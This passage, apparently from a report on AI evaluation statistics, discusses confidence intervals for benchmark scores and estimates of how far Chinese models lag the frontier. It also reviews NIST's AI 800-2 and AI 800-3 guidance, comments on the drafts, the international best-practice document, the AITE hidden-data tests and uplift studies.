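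√(2*F*) × *s* × √(1/*n* + (*t* − *t̄*)² ÷ Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²)

Here *n* is the number of frontier models, *t*ᵢ are their release dates, *t̄* is the average date, *s* is the typical distance of the points from the line, and *F* is a value from a standard statistical table. The band is narrowest at the average date and widens towards both ends, so it is less precise for the newest models, which are usually of interest. With ten frontier models, the band would be about 30% wider than ordinary intervals.

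The band shows how uncertain the line is if progress is linear, but it doesn't account for the choice of benchmarks or the possibility that progress has sped up. The selection of frontier models can also bias the line, because a model that scores high by chance is more likely to count as a new record.

Other estimates of the lag are in the same range. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek's technical paper says V4 trails the frontier by about three to six months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI bases this on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which also combines many benchmarks into one scale.

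CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is therefore not unusual. There is more disagreement about whether the gap is growing. The Decoder notes that CAISI's chart shows it widening, while Artificial Analysis's index shows it roughly constant. Comparing CAISI's two lag estimates can't settle this, because they come from different benchmark suites.

Epoch AI's figures also show why points and months can give different impressions. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight index points since January 2026. It also calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take almost seven months. The two lags can both be correct because the frontier moves in jumps. Just after a major release, the gap in points is large even if the previous leader is only a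 few months old.

Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals for its scores. The interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, a range that equals nearly three months of progress at the same pace. A difference of one or two months between estimates of the Chinese lag is therefore not strong evidence that the estimates disagree.

### The methodology paper

In May, CAISI said it planned to release a fuller account of its methodology "in the near future". In July, its page on Kimi K3 still referred readers to earlier reports. As of early December 2026, NIST's list of the centre's updates did not include the fuller account.

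In the two published appendices, CAISI explains the 1PL equation but not how it calculated the confidence intervals or whether it treated the task difficulties as fixed or random. It is therefore unclear whether the margin of plus or minus 28 points applies only to the tasks in the suite or also to similar tasks, a choice that NIST AI 800-3 asks evaluators to state.

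## Where the report stands among official evaluation guidance

NIST AI 800-3 covers how to analyse benchmark results. A separate NIST draft, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers how to choose and run a benchmark. In an automated evaluation, software marks the answers. CAISI released the draft on 30 January 2026, about three weeks before it announced AI 800-3, and accepted comments until 31 March.

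### NIST AI 800-2

The draft's practices are voluntary. They are mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or independently test AI, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft divides an evaluation into three stages.

Evaluators begin by defining their objectives and selecting benchmarks. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI wants evaluators to record how they will use the results and whether each benchmark measures the capability of interest directly or only by proxy. Automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks with answers that software can verify, and less well for subjective tasks or those that involve people.

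Evaluators then design the test procedure, run it and look for bugs. CAISI considers the choice of whether to allow internet access especially important, because a model that can search the web may find the answers there.

For the last stage, analysis and reporting, CAISI recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested. As the Princeton University comment on the draft notes, the draft also names two sources of variation that add together: randomness in the model's answers and the hypothetical sampling of test items. These correspond to the two terms in the variance formula for generalized accuracy, *W* ÷ (*nk*) and *B* ÷ *n*. The draft treats the number of trials per item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and warns that the analysis may not account for the prompt format or the test environment.

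CAISI also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items, which readers need for paired comparisons.

NIST had not announced a final version by early December 2026. NIST's list of the centre's updates doesn't include one.

### Comments on the draft

CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments it received, so the only public ones are those their writers released. Two of the most detailed, one from researchers at Princeton and one from a civil society coalition, address AI 800-2, not AI 800-3.

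The Princeton researchers, whose data on agent reliability appear above, want NIST to make reliability an objective of evaluation alongside capability. They argue that running each task several times should be a basic requirement, not an option. They want evaluators to report the worst outcomes as well as the average. They also want evaluators to say whether a claim applies to an agent working alone or one supervised by a person, because an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to replace one.

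If the total number of trials is fixed, requiring repeated trials means testing fewer items, which widens the margin of error for generalized accuracy. With the variances from the earlier example (*B* = 0.10 and *W* = 0.06), 1,000 trials spread over 1,000 items give a margin of 2.5 points, while five trials on each of 200 items give 4.6 points. Two trials on each of 500 items give 3.2 points and still let the evaluator estimate how consistent the model is, so a requirement of two trials would be easier to justify than the five the researchers used.

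The researchers also found that wrong answer keys can distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. For example, an agent that is confident about a correct solution looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers removed tasks with known errors from τ-bench, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

The civil society coalition led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) is more concerned with the choice of what to measure. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), with 18 signatories, draws on a test in which several language models recommended houses to potential buyers. NFHA was looking for racial bias and *steering*, the practice of directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. It concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come in the first stage,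 when evaluators choose what to measure, because a well-run evaluation can still miss the most serious harms.

The coalition asks NIST to make testing for discrimination an objective of evaluations in fields such as housing, lending and employment, and to support new benchmarks for those fields. It also wants human review alongside automated scoring. In NFHA's test, staff who read the raw data found invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

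The coalition wants evaluators to report performance separately for each protected group, which leaves fewer results per group and makes each estimate less precise. If a model scores 80% on 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is 2.5 points, but for a group with 100 of those questions it is 7.8 points at the same score. A test for unequal treatment can be more precise if the evaluator sends each request twice, changing only the buyer's race, and compares the answers in pairs. The evaluator also has to repeat each version, because a model's answers to the same request can vary by chance.

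The coalition often asks NIST to "require" something, but AI 800-2 is voluntary. Even if NIST adopted every request, an evaluator could ignore the guidance unless a law or contract made it binding.

### Responses to AI 800-3

AI 800-3 has attracted much less public discussion. The outside commentary that is easy to find, such as that from the trade publication Executive Gov and the blog Future Ethics, briefly summarizes the report and doesn't criticize its statistics. This may be partly because NIST invited questions and comments by email but announced no formal comment period.

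Even the Princeton researchers don't mention AI 800-3, although NIST had published it almost six weeks before they submitted their comment. They asked NIST to add guidance on splitting variance into its sources, which AI 800-3 already demonstrates. CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 don't cite it either.

### The international best-practice document

*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AI 800-2. It is for third-party evaluators, who test other organizations' models, and covers existing automated tests. The network was formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom.

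The United States took a leading part in the work that led to the document. CAISI hosted network members and outside experts in San Diego in December 2025, and says the preliminary consensus that emerged reflects many of its own efforts, including AI 800-2.

Much of the advice concerns *elicitation*, the process of adjusting prompts and settings until a model performs as well as it can. If evaluators adjust the prompt until the model does well on certain questions, its score on those questions will be too high. The network therefore recommends separate questions for tuning and for the final test, and suggests 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the test as a starting point.

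That split would make scores on a small benchmark less precise. On GPQA-Diamond, it would leave only 40 to 59 questions for the final test. For a model with 80% accuracy and one trial per question, the margin of error would grow from 5.6 points to between 10 and 12. The network says its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of items matters more than the share. An evaluator with few questions could tune the prompt on a similar benchmark and keep all of GPQA-Diamond for the final score.

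On statistics, the network recommends running several trials per item, calculating how many items the evaluation needs, and reporting a standard error or interval with the results. It notes that answers can vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider's servers group requests. *W* may therefore be above zero at that setting, so evaluators should measure it rather than assume it is zero.

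The network leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. It doesn't say whether an interval should describe accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or on similar ones, so two evaluators could follow its advice and report intervals of very different widths for the same scores. AI 800-3 addresses this problem, but it isn't in the bibliography of the network's document. The bibliography does include HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's Bayesian framework, and the initial public draft of AI 800-2.

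### Construct validity

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the concept, or *construct*, it is supposed to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The International Network advises evaluators to define the construct precisely, state what they have left out, and measure its parts separately where possible. It also recommends explaining why the chosen tasks are relevant, comparing the benchmark with others, and discussing its weaknesses.

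A precise interval doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Suppose a company tests a housing assistant on 10,000 factual questions about property listings, and it gets 90% right. The 95% interval for its accuracy on similar questions is 89.4% to 90.6%. This result doesn't show whether the assistant treats buyers fairly, because it could describe every house accurately and still send Black and white buyers to different neighbourhoods. Asking ten times as many questions about listings would shrink the margin of error to 0.2 points but provide no more information about fairness.

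NFHA raises a similar concern under the heading of contamination, warning that systems may do well on a benchmark because the benchmark doesn't test the full range of discriminatory patterns. This is a problem of construct validity, and keeping the questions secret would not solve it.

The scoring rule also affects what a test measures. Some evaluators count an item as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. A model with a 50% chance of solving each item on each attempt would average 50% with one attempt per item, but about 97% with five. Someone who plans to ask each question once should use the 50% figure, even if the 97% figure has a very narrow interval around it.

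Generalized accuracy describes performance on questions like those in the benchmark, which could test the wrong skill even if none of them are faulty. A benchmark therefore still needs construct validity. Judging whether its questions represent scientific ability, or predict how useful a model will be in a laboratory, requires knowledge of science and of laboratory work.

The three documents cover different parts of the work:

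| Part of the evaluation | AI 800-2 draft | International document | AI 800-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to measure | First stage | Covers construct validity in detail | Separates two kinds of accuracy |
| Running the test | Second stage | Covers it, with most detail on elicitation | Not its subject |
| Estimating the error | Third stage | Recommends an error estimate | Main subject |
| Interpreting the result | Recommends qualified claims | Out of scope | Explains which questions a result applies to |

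*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a broader NIST draft, introduces a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organization's goals. Organizations can apply it as needed. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 6 October.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is firmer. Its safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold under real-world conditions) and reproducibility, as the International Network notes. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign accept its requirements.

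### Federal procurement

Government purchasing could give statistical methods more influence. In March 2026 CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. The memorandum concerns USAi, a GSA platform where federal agencies can try out and adopt AI systems.

CAISI and GSA will develop guidelines for testing AI systems before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). GSA wants testing to be clearer and more consistent. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that CAISI will select and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests.

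The announcement doesn't require agencies to use any particular statistical method, and it doesn't mention AI 800-3. The guidelines could still adopt that report's methods.

Suppose an agency accepts any model that scores at least 80% on 200 questions, with one trial each. A model with a generalized accuracy of 78% would pass more than a quarter of the time, and one with 82% would fail about a fifth of the time. If the agency instead required the lower end of the 95% interval to reach 80%, a model would need to score 85%. That would exclude most unsuitable models but also many good ones. More questions would reduce both kinds of mistake, but the agency would still need an error estimate to know how often to expect them.

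### Tests on hidden data

NIST designed its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) to reduce the risk of contamination. Organizations provide unpublished datasets, and NIST runs models on them without showing the data to the models' developers. In its road map of 24 July, NIST (2026) plans to expand the programme in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas.

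Taking part is voluntary, but participants must accept the programme's rules. NIST posts the results of all submitted systems with the submitting organizations' names, and commits to publishing measures of uncertainty with the scores.

The programme began with three tests, which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes. All of them ask a model to interpret images, and none resembles the question-and-answer benchmarks in AI 800-3. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives scores for one example model, where lower is better:

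| Test | Trials | Measure of error | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the state of a quantum dot, a tiny device that can hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Checking reported variants in a person's DNA | 10,000 | Average of two error rates | 0.5606 (0.5492 to 0.5721) |
| Recognising public safety events in video frames | 3,000 | Weighted sum of two error rates | 0.0688 (0.0309 to 0.104) |

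The genomics result is precise, but it doesn't show why the example model failed. Random guessing would give an average error rate of 0.5, so the model did worse than guessing, and the interval makes bad luck an unlikely explanation. The model may have misread the images or misunderstood the question, and NIST would need to examine its answers to find out which.

The public safety result is much less precise, even with 3,000 trials. The upper end of its interval is more than three times the lower end. A few errors of the more heavily weighted type probably account for much of the score.

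AITE does not appear to draw on AI 800-3. In its specification for the genomics test, NIST (2026) says it will calculate uncertainty with bootstrap methods and cites Bradley Efron's original paper on them. If NIST resamples the images, as is usual, the interval will describe performance on similar images, much as an interval for generalized accuracy does. The test has 10,000 images, so the earlier warnings about using the bootstrap on small tests matter little.

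"Similar" has a narrow meaning here, because the genomics test uses images chosen from difficult regions of the genome. NIST warns in its *FAQs* on AITE that performance on the programme's tasks "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks". It hopes some generalization will be possible once the programme has many more datasets. This is close to the distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy, though the FAQs don't use those terms.

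### Studies of people who use AI

On 24 November 2026 NIST announced *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), a draft of recommended practices for studying *uplift*, the extent to which AI helps people perform a task. The draft doesn't require anyone to run such studies, and it is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Its entry in NIST's list of updates doesn't mention AI 800-3, and it is unclear whether the draft draws on that report.

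Uplift studies are often randomized trials in which some people have access to an AI system and others don't. These trials can measure how much access helps people, which a benchmark can't, because a model that scores well alone may be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask it or can't recognise its mistakes.

People are more expensive to test than models, so samples tend to be small. Suppose 60% of 20 people succeed at a task with AI, and 40% of 20 others succeed without it. The 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference is plus or minus 30 points, so the result doesn't show whether the AI helped. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 185 people in each group. Giving each person ten tasks would help less than recruiting ten times as many people, because one person's results tend to be alike, just as a model's repeated answers to one question are.

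The mixed models in AI 800-3 would suit such data. An analyst could use a fixed effect for access to AI and random effects for people and tasks:

log-odds of success = effect of AI access + person's ability + task's easiness

If AI helps much more with some tasks than with others, the analyst also needs a random effect for how much it helps with each task, similar to the model-by-item effect for a benchmark.
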